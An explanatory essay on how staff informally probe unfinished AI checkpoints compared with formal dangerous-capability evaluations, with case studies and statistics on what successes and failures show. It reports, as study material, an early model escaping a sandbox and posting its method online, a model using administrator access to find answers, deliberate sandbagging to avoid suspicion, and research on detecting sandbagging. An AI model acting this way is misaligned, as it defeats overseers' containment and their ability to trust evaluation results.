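# Informal testing of AI models during training, and what it means for safety evaluation

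## Checkpoints, formal evaluations and the gap between them

Informal testing during training means that staff at a company building a large language model try out the unfinished model by hand. An engineer might ask it a few questions or give it a piece of real work, then look at the results. These companies also run formal evaluations to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems or take over much of the work of AI research. They use the results when deciding on safeguards and release. Informal testing doesn't have to inform those decisions, but it can start much earlier, and staff may learn something about a model that their company has not yet established.

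### How a training run produces checkpoints

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to predict how a text continues. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, software processes an enormous body of text in batches and slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Engineers save the weights at intervals, partly as insurance against a crash. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, though company documents often say "snapshot". Anyone with access can load a checkpoint and use it as a model while training continues.

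A checkpoint from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically show the model examples of good replies, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Post-training also produces a series of checkpoints, and abilities can change a good deal during it. Benchmark results may give testers little information about an early model before fine-tuning, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Poor results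 from an early checkpoint are therefore weak evidence about the finished model.

Near the end the company picks a release candidate, the version it proposes to ship. It may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards and so answers requests the public version would refuse. Testers want this version because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. A company usually publishes its test results in a document called a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, several scores on tasks related to known biological weapons come from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, because refusals lower scores on those tests. The experts therefore mostly examined a version closely related to the model customers got, rather than that model itself. Even the helpful-only version sometimes refused,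 though Anthropic thought the effect too small to change its conclusions.

Before releasing a model to customers, a company usually deploys it internally, which means its own staff and systems use it for real work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own testing and monitoring.

### Three kinds of testing

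The first results from a new checkpoint are usually automated scores. The training team sets up software that gives new checkpoints a fixed set of questions, in mathematics or programming for instance, and plots the scores without anyone needing to read the answers. The plot is useful for spotting a training run that has gone wrong, but it is a poor way to find abilities that the questions don't cover. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that automated tests in general are quick but often give an incomplete picture.

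Informal probing means prompting a checkpoint without a fixed protocol, a fixed sample size or a duty to report. Researchers, engineers and anyone else with access can do it at any time from the first checkpoint that gives usable answers. It produces an impression and perhaps a saved chat or a message to a colleague, but it may leave no record at all. Companies see value in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included, for the first time, a section of "Impressions", made up partly of striking outputs that staff had collected over several weeks of testing. Anthropic said it included the section because formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of a model's character.

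A formal evaluation is a planned test of a dangerous capability that follows a written method and informs a company decision. Specialist teams run it, often with outside experts. They repeat some tests during training and run others only once, late in the process, because those take so long. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the least demanding approach compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company already considers safe. If the new model scores higher, testers may look for a specific skill whose absence has so far held attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most demanding approach simulates a large part of an attack and measures how much further people get with the model than without it.

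Formal evaluations take considerable labour. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. A separate task in designing RNA sequences used results from 57 human participants for comparison. Experts in chemical and biological defence also rated the model's help on a written scale from 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, the kind of insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. Even with this scale, two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

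Much of the effort in such a test goes into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training that testers use to get a model to show its full ability. For the automated biology tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model tools, studied the cases where it failed and rewrote the prompts to deal with them. Such tests aim to measure capability, which is what a model can do when testers make it try, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. A model may be capable of writing an attack on a computer network but have almost no propensity to do so. Casual use shows some mixture of the two, and it can be hard to tell them apart.

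These kinds of testing overlap. An automated benchmark becomes part of a formal evaluation once somebody has written down the method and tied the result to a decision. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score from each test. Formal evaluations can also draw on people's impressions. The model scored so high on many of the objective tests that they no longer distinguished it from a more dangerous one, so Anthropic relied partly on reports from internal users, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". It also had to pick a single earlier checkpoint for the slow expert tests, and did so using automated results and "internal knowledge of the differences between snapshots", which could include what staff had noticed by hand.

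### Frameworks, thresholds and determinations

Formal evaluations have consequences because of frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with published policies. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, and commitments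 on when or how often to evaluate in nine.

A threshold is the level of capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A trigger is the event or measurement that obliges the company to start a formal evaluation, and a determination is the company's official decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's model Astra is a simple example. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking ability called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says a model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach this level. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it concluded that Astra was its first model to do so. The early judgement served as the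 trigger, and the later conclusion was the determination. In other cases, the trigger may be a date, a test score or an amount of training.

A company may measure training in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient, which multiply to a ninefold increase. A company may also add a safety buffer by setting a test's warning threshold below the dangerous level. If experts think the danger begins at 80 marks out of 100, the company might start its slower tests at 60, to allow for weak elicitation and for further progress before the next test.

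At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached the High threshold, one level below Critical, in any of the three areas the company tracks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic generally bases its final view of a model's risk on both the release candidate and the trends it saw during training.

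Timing matters more at the higher thresholds. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR reproduces, a model at High needs safeguards against misuse before release, but a model at Critical needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. During development, the model may exist only as a series of checkpoints. If a month passes between the first suspicion that a model has reached Critical and the determination that it has, the required safeguards may be missing for that month.

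OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for capability evaluations during development as well as before deployment. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting these rules.

### What "ungoverned" would mean

Two cases suggest a gap between what developers learn informally and what formal evaluations show. Anthropic arranged a special 24-hour review before wide staff use of Claude Mythos Preview because of what it called early indications in training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use exposed failures that its evaluations had missed. Neither case settles whether a rule applied or whether anyone broke one.

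To call informal probing "ungoverned" is to claim that up to three rules are missing:

- **Who may probe.** Such a rule would name the staff who may load a given checkpoint, at what stage of training and with which tools.
- **What they must record.** At a minimum this would cover the checkpoint, the prompt, the output and the number of attempts.
- **When a finding obliges action.** Somebody would have to start a formal evaluation, restrict access or inform a named officer once a finding was serious enough.

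A company can have one of these without the others. For example, security controls against weight theft already limit who can load a checkpoint, but they do not require anyone to record what the checkpoint did.

It is unclear whether the rules are missing, but several documents suggest that at least some exist. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, undertake some open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour as well as listed abilities. OpenAI consults internal experts for its risk assessments, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and staff can escalate possible safety incidents, if the summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* is right. OpenAI has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026),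 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still working on the framework that would codify this.

Some of these provisions cover less than they appear to. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, openly or anonymously, and promises to investigate promptly. But an engineer who finds that a checkpoint is unexpectedly good at hacking has not seen a breach. An incident channel has a similar limit, since a surprising ability is not obviously an incident. Anthropic also plans to collect and analyse logs of all critical AI development activities. These could preserve a record of a probing session, but somebody would still have to notice that the session mattered.

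### From first checkpoint to release

The table follows an invented model through 24 weeks. The dates are illustrative, and a real run may be faster or slower.

| Week | What happens | What some staff have seen | What the company has established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers save the first pretraining checkpoint | Very little, since it only continues text | Automated scores |
| 10 | Pretraining ends, and brief fine-tuning gives a checkpoint that answers questions | It programs better than the previous model | Automated scores, in line with the trend |
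| 14 | Reinforcement learning has run for two weeks | An engineer gets a working attack on an old piece of software and tells two colleagues | Nothing about hacking |
| 16 | Effective compute reaches the level that triggers formal evaluation | A dozen people have tried variations on the attack | Formal tests begin on the checkpoint from week 15 |
| 18 | Internal deployment begins | Several hundred staff use a newer checkpoint every day | Partial results for the week 15 checkpoint |
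| 20 | The company picks a release candidate | Regular users know its strengths well | A full expert report on the week 15 checkpoint, and quick tests of the candidate |
| 21 | The company makes its determination | | The model has crossed the hacking threshold |
| 24 | The company releases the model with added safeguards | | A published system card |

Informal knowledge can be ahead of formal evaluation from week 14 until the determination in week 21. In week 14, the engineer has a result, but the company has not measured hacking at all. By week 18 there is a second gap, because hundreds of people are working with a newer checkpoint than the one under formal test. If a rule had required someone to act on the engineer's attack, the evaluation could have started two weeks sooner. That early start might have been unnecessary, though, if the attack turned out to be a copy of one already published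 online.

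## How staff probe a checkpoint and what they have found

The week 14 engineer is fictional, but several researchers have described what they did with a real model before its release. Some of the fullest accounts are about GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. They come from outsiders with early access, who were free to talk once the model was public. People inside the companies have often told journalists no more than a sentence or two.

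### Getting access and choosing what to try

Fortune (2023) reported at the launch of GPT-4 that OpenAI had spent about six months fine-tuning it for safety and ease of use. During that time, OpenAI let some outsiders see or use the model. Microsoft, which had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI, saw a demonstration in September 2022. A limited number of its staff then got access after signing a non-disclosure agreement. Four Microsoft researchers later told the story in the *This American Life* radio episode *Greetings, People Of Earth*.

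OpenAI also offered a preview to some of its customers. One was Nathan Labenz of Waymark, a company that makes 30-second video commercials, who spent two months testing the model full-time. His account, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, describes the first few hours in unusual detail. The model had a code name and no chat window. It would also answer a question about how to kill as many people as possible, so OpenAI's safety training was clearly far from complete.

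Labenz started with a list of tasks that earlier models had failed. He recalls Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying at the launch that everyone at the company has a favourite task of this kind and tries it on the next model. Labenz first found that the model could write a Waymark script from instructions alone, with no examples to copy, which no previous model had come close to doing. He then tested counting, because script length matters a great deal in a 30-second commercial and older models might produce three words or seven when he wanted five. He asked for a batch of opening sentences for children's stories, each exactly seven words long, and every one had seven.

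A list like this is fairly useful, because someone who has watched models fail at a task for a year knows what failure looks like and will spot a change immediately. But it covers only what that person happens to care about, and mostly things the last model was already expected to do.

Labenz next replayed real consultations. He knew that language models make things up, and that a false answer is hard to catch in a field you don't know, so he chose problems he had already paid a doctor, a lawyer or a mechanic to help with. He told GPT-4 to play that role and described the same problem. In one case a dentist had stuck a lump of white material to the back of his tooth, on the theory that pressure from his tongue would straighten it. GPT-4 replied that none of the possible explanations sounded like standard dental practice. It mentioned that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet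 light, which Labenz then remembered. It also recommended a numbing injection and grinding the lump off. A second dentist had in fact ground it off, but without the injection.

Labenz says that he did not pick the best cases and rarely had to adjust a prompt. The hard part was finding situations where he could judge the answer. If he had invented a pain in his leg, he would not have known the correct diagnosis. But he already knew how each consultation had ended when he wrote the prompts, so he may have steered the model without meaning to.

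Company staff can also learn about a model by using it for ordinary work. Anthropic reports heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for coding, generating data and other work that the model does with some independence. A programmer who gives a new checkpoint the same sort of job they gave last week's will notice if the new one finishes without help and the earlier one needed it.

### Comparing models and spreading the word

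The simplest comparison is to give the same prompt to an old model and a new one. Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, then added the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point upwards. The better answer is obvious without a scoring rule. Bubeck and his colleagues had made up the puzzle, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen it in training.

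Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, used a less careful test. He asked about two men, John and Mark, and a cat that one of them moves while the other is out of the room. GPT-4 correctly worked out where each man would look for the cat. The question tests whether a model can keep track of what different people believe, which earlier models had done badly at. Lee found the result so unsettling that he lost sleep over it, but it is less informative than the result with the eggs, because this type of puzzle is well known and GPT-4 could have learned the pattern from published versions.

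Testers shared such results informally. Bubeck texted a colleague, Ece Kamar, that the model could make images. Because the non-disclosure agreement stopped the Microsoft researchers from talking to anyone without access, a small group met in a conference room every Friday to share their latest findings. Labenz sent OpenAI a stream of Slack messages, and within two days he was telling the company that the importance of what it had made could not be overstated. He could still reread those messages months later, but a conversation in a conference room may leave no record.

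Anthropic has since given such reports a small place in its official documents. The system card for Mythos Preview has a heading for "casual reports related to alignment" from pilot use, next to one for automated monitoring. Anthropic also says it found some of the problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally.

### The unicorn drawings

The best-known informal test of an unfinished model began when Bubeck woke up one night wondering whether GPT-4 could draw. The version he had could handle only text, so the drawing had to be written as code. He asked for a unicorn, which his young daughter loved, in TikZ, an obscure language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. He explained in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he was fairly sure no such drawing existed online. The code produced a crude but recognisable animal with an oval body, rectangular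 legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn.

Kamar assumed that the model had memorised a unicorn. To check, the researchers removed the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way and gave the result to a fresh session of GPT-4, explaining that the unicorn needed a horn. The model put one on the head. Simple copying would not easily explain that, since the model had to work out from altered code which of several shapes was the head. The researchers had moved from playing with the model to running a small experiment, although they still had no written plan or set number of trials.

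Bubeck and his co-authors also repeated the original prompt while OpenAI was still refining the model. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) shows three unicorns drawn at roughly equal intervals over about a month, and the later ones are clearly more sophisticated. This comes close to a strict comparison of checkpoints, with one model, one prompt and several dates. Anyone can run the prompt in a minute, and the results need no explanation.

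Three drawings are very few, though, because a language model usually gives a different answer each time it runs, and one good unicorn could be luck. An outside developer later wrote a program, *GPT Unicorn* (adamkdean, 2023), that prompted the released GPT-4 to draw a unicorn every day, and published the archive. A long series like that gives viewers some idea of how much the drawings vary from day to day, which they need to know before reading much into any single improvement.

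Bubeck worked in this open-ended way mainly because GPT-4 might already have seen the standard benchmarks during training. Google had put a hidden code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, so that people could tell whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck also thought the existing benchmarks were too easy. Tests designed for people were also unsuitable, because they take certain human abilities for granted. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website offering practice interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, but such interviews do not check whether a candidate can remember today's work tomorrow, which GPT-4 could not do. Finally, much of what the model did well had no single correct answer. For example, a film review that differs from the one in the answer key may be better or worse.

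These are good reasons not to rely on benchmarks, but they are not evidence that a researcher's impressions are reliable. Bubeck concluded from the unicorn that GPT-4 "really understood something", and went on to describe the model as a form of general intelligence. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the Microsoft paper showed interesting phenomena but also made "some really over-the-top claims". That distinction seems fair, because the drawings are good evidence that GPT-4 could write code that put a unicorn's parts in sensible places, but much weaker evidence of general understanding.

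Using the same methods, Bubeck's group did find serious weaknesses in GPT-4. They gave it a short sum and asked which single digit to change to alter the total in a particular way. A person would try a few digits and see what happened. GPT-4 gave a wrong digit, chosen more or less at random, and its defense of that answer contained further mistakes.

### Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. Bloomberg later described one of the first tests in *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, and OODA Loop carries a short extract under the same title. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, was at a wedding in Bali that February. One evening, between events, he opened his laptop to see how much trouble the new model could cause, and the results staggered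 him. The test probably took place in the last days of the month, because Anthropic had only just made the model available for internal review.

It is debatable whether this counts as informal probing. Anthropic pays Carlini to find out whether hackers could use its models for spying, theft or sabotage, so he was doing his job, and he knew much better than most staff what to look for. But the session took place one evening during a wedding and was not a planned evaluation. It was probably closest to expert exploration that came before the formal results.

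Carlini's colleagues reacted similarly. Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, 15 employees who test the company's models by playing the attacker. Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI* quotes Graham as telling Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." The biggest difference was that Mythos could exploit security flaws by itself. It found several in the core of Linux, the operating system beneath much of modern computing, and could chain them into a working attack.

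Graham was speaking from memory, and his remark suited Anthropic, which was presenting Mythos as a leap forward. David Sacks, then an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that a growing number of people were wondering whether Anthropic was crying wolf. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found that Mythos was a step up from earlier models. This supports Graham on the size of the change, but the only evidence of how quickly his team noticed it is the team's own account.

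Anthropic had mostly been trying to make Mythos smarter and better at programming in general, and the model's skill at breaking into computers was a by-product, according to Wiblin (2026) in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a podcast episode based on the company's own documents. Anthropic already had tests for hacking, but Mythos scored close to 100% on them, so staff instead told the model to look for unknown flaws in real, fully updated software.

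Mythos found a great many flaws, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, that would let an attacker take over a machine without a password. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had checked millions of times. Carlini said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks with Mythos than in the rest of his life. Engineers with no particular security training also asked the model to search for flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. That may be the most worrying detail, because it suggests that Carlini's results did not depend on his expertise.

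Staff began learning what Mythos could do before Anthropic had finished making it, and later versions received more training to correct bad behaviour. By the time Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, it had decided to offer the model only to selected partners for defensive work. Bloomberg's *An AI So Powerful Anthropic Kept It From the Public* (2026) describes this as turning the model into a cybersecurity stress test. The system card attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking, though Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

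### A base model that named its user

A few people outside OpenAI had access to GPT-4's base model, the version from before post-training, and some of them happened to find that it could sometimes identify who had written a sample of text. Few people would have thought to look for this ability.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reportedly tried to use the base model as a writing assistant by setting up an imaginary conversation in which an AI would help him with a draft. The AI character kept insisting that the draft was by Drexler. In another case, a fairly well-known programmer gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two continuations, it produced a link to where she kept her drafts, and the link included her name.

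Models plausibly learn to identify authors because knowing who wrote a text makes it much easier to predict how it continues. Someone who always writes about the same subject in the same style is likely to keep doing so. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up clues about the writer, even though no engineer tried to teach it to identify people. Post-training may then hide this ability. Developers train assistants to avoid making things up, which also makes them reluctant to guess a name from a couple of paragraphs, so a tester who only talks to the assistant might never see it identify an author.

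These tests were very informal. They happened after pretraining, while the users were trying to get some writing done. The accounts are second-hand, and nobody counted how often the model named the wrong person or no one at all. Both writers had a public reputation, so the model's training data probably included a good deal of their work, and these cases don't show that GPT-4 could identify just anybody. The ability could still matter for safety. For instance, an attacker might use it to link an anonymous account to a real person and then write that person a more convincing fraudulent email.

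### The discoveries of late 2026

In March 2023, Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not discover new mathematics. He thought a later model might, and imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

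Mills identifies the kind of person who used Claude and the kind of model it was, but most of what happened is still unknown. The mathematician may have tried a favourite unsolved problem on a new model, much as Labenz worked through his list, and been astonished when it worked. Or Anthropic may have planned the attempt for months and used a great deal of computing power. It would also help to know whether the model was still in training at the time, how many attempts failed, and how much of the argument came from the mathematician. The proof is correct regardless, but these details affect how early somebody at Anthropic could have known that the model was capable of this.

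Even less is public about the discoveries in cryptography. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, presumably because the details could help an attacker.

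"Testing" might refer to a formal evaluation of code-breaking ability, or to a staff cryptographer trying something out of curiosity. Outsiders cannot tell which, or how long the companies took to get from a first suspicion to a confirmed result. Since both companies found weaknesses independently, it seems more likely that the strongest models had become good enough at this kind of mathematics for several people to notice than that one gifted tester had a lucky session.

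These models were not necessarily close to release. According to Mills, many employees at both companies no longer believe that their most powerful internal models can be released safely. If they are right, staff might keep using such a model and making discoveries with it for a long time, with no launch date to prompt a final round of tests.

### Why a fixed test misses these things

To write a test, somebody has to choose a task, define success and find a reason to spend time on it, which is difficult for an ability that nobody expects. There was little reason to check whether a text-only model could draw until Bubeck's night-time experiment, but a test was easy to design once he had seen the first unicorn. Similarly, a tester could measure how well a model identifies authors by collecting unpublished paragraphs by a hundred writers, asking the model for names and counting the correct ones,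 but somebody like Drexler first had to notice that this was worth measuring.

Mythos illustrates a different problem. People already knew that a language model might be good at hacking, and Anthropic had tests ready, but Mythos scored too high for them to measure its ability, a problem called saturation. If a model solves all 40 tasks in a test, a model twice as capable will get the same score. A harder test can solve the problem for a while. Wiblin cites one in which models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous Claude model succeeded 1% of the time, and Mythos 72%. But a harder test takes time to build, and in the meantime the only way to learn more about the model is to use it.

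Tests can also miss behavior they weren't designed to check. During one exercise, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model escaped and reached the internet. It then emailed the researcher in charge and, without being told to, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. A program that checked only whether the model had escaped would have recorded only a success. The researcher learned something about the model's propensities as well as its capabilities because people were looking at everything it did.

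Open-ended use also has blind spots, which depend on the interests of whoever has access. Carlini tried hacking because that is his profession, and Labenz asked about video scripts and his teeth. If a company gives a new checkpoint to 200 programmers, it will probably soon hear about a jump in programming ability. But a similar jump in virology could go unnoticed for weeks, because few of them would ask about viruses and fewer still could tell a good answer from a bad one.

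## What a success or a failure in informal probing shows

One verified success shows that a model has an ability, even if many other attempts fail. Suppose one tester gets a checkpoint to write a working attack on a piece of software, and fifty others try and fail. The checkpoint can write the attack, at least with that tester's prompt and tools. If all fifty-one had failed, that would be only weak evidence that the checkpoint couldn't do it, because the testers could have asked badly, stopped too early or been unlucky.

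Informal probing is well suited to showing that a model can do something, since proving that takes no protocol or sample size. Nicholas Carlini's evening of testing Claude Mythos Preview could show that the model was able to attack real software, but if he had found nothing, Anthropic would have learned very little.

### Checking a success

A model may succeed because it has memorised the answer. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for this in several ways. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model still got 24% of the answers right with its web access and reasoning switched off. Some of those responses contained long, genuine deductions, so Anthropic considers the score on short responses, 15.1%, a better upper limit on memorisation. For a test of reading scientific charts, most of the questions and answers were in the training data, so Anthropic altered 100 items to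 change the correct answer, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. The model scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memory probably explained little of its score. An informal tester can do much the same in a minute by changing the details of a puzzle and asking again, as the Microsoft researchers did when they turned the unicorn around.

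A prompt can also give away part of the answer. If an engineer asks whether line 40 of a program mishandles long passwords, the engineer has already found the flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, tests whether a model can reproduce a known weakness in real software from a general description of it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 out of 1. That is good evidence that it can reproduce a flaw somebody has described, but weaker evidence that it can find one unaided.

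Models that can operate a computer sometimes find the answer to a task instead of working it out. In one automated research task, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview using administrator access to locate the data it was supposed to predict. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the model was extremely good at prediction.

The most common problem with informal reports is probably that people pass on only the surprising outputs. If 200 staff each ask a checkpoint five yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random will get all five right one time in 32, so about six people will see a perfect score, and they are the most likely to tell their colleagues. Selective reporting doesn't undermine a success that luck could hardly produce, such as a working attack, but it does make the success rate impossible to work out, because nobody counted the failures. To guard against luck, *How Inference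 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts.

### What a failure leaves open

Many failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. The software around the model may cut off the instructions, a time limit may expire, or the model may refuse. The scoring may also be wrong. Anthropic, for example, found that it had been marking some correct solutions to a hacking benchmark as incorrect.

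Sometimes a model does worse than it could because of how the task is set up. In the Firefox hacking test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws. Anthropic read a few transcripts and suspects that the model kept choosing those two flaws, couldn't exploit them and neglected the others. A tester who saw only the original version would have underrated the model.

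A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists sandbagging alongside two more ordinary causes of underperformance. A model may have learned a reluctance to do harmful tasks, or it may imitate how a human would approach a problem when another approach would work better. For example, AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so an agent that copied the humans might well have done worse.

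Further training can remove underperformance, but only if the model also underperforms during that training. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one strategically important task, and that task is in the test half, training on the other five may not fix the problem. The developer would then mistake the model's failure for inability.

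In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can spot a model that deliberately underperforms. One team took five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly when it read transcripts, varied prompts and examined the models' internal activity, and two once the rules let it train the models as well. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored each underperforming model to full performance. However, the same training sometimes improved the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The underperforming models were trained to sandbag, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might be harder to correct. Still,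 the result suggests that rewording a prompt is a poor check on a suspicious failure and that even a little training works better.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and researchers reviewed the twenty it flagged. They classed one as possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found several ways to cheat and chose a lower-scoring one because a perfect score would look suspicious. In four other cases it found a way to cheat but chose not to use it, and got a lower score as a result, sometimes zero. Declining to cheat is good behaviour, but it makes a test of ability harder to interpret.

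### How many tries it takes

Even with a good prompt and the right tools, a model may succeed only occasionally. If the chance of success on each try is p, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows what this means for 500 prompts, roughly what 20 people might send in an afternoon.

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 500 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
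|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 30,000 |
| 0.0002% | 0.1% | 1.5 million |

The same formula shows which success rates 500 failures can rule out. Setting (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.6%. If the true success rate were higher, 500 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. So 500 failures are compatible with a model that succeeds once in every 200 attempts.

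These calculations assume the tries are independent, but informal tries rarely are. People tend to reuse a prompt with small changes, so if the first version fails because of its wording, the next twenty probably will too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's prompts. Suppose 20 people send 25 similar prompts each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 500 ÷ 5.8 = 86 independent ones, and the upper limit on p rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%. In the extreme case, where each person's prompts all succeed or all fail together, the 500 prompts carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the limit is about 14%.

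The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. When every prompt has failed, testers can't estimate the correlation from the results and have to judge it from the prompts themselves. Prompts that look varied can still be closely related. For example, Anthropic started Mythos Preview from 50 categories of Firefox crash, with five attempts at each, and almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws.

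A single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. One success in 20 tries gives an estimate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. A rate below that range would make even one success very unlikely, and a rate above it would make more than one very likely.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A success rate of 0.1% is useless to somebody who can't tell the one good answer from 999 bad ones. But an attacker who can check each attempt automatically can run 3,000 of them and will probably succeed at least once. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hacking often allows such checks, since an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. However, a real target may stop repeated attempts by locking an account after a few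 failed logins.

Prompts also differ in how likely they are to work. If each prompt i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). One prompt with a 50% chance is more likely to produce a success than 500 prompts with a 0.1% chance each. This is why an expert with a good idea can learn more in less time than a much larger group.

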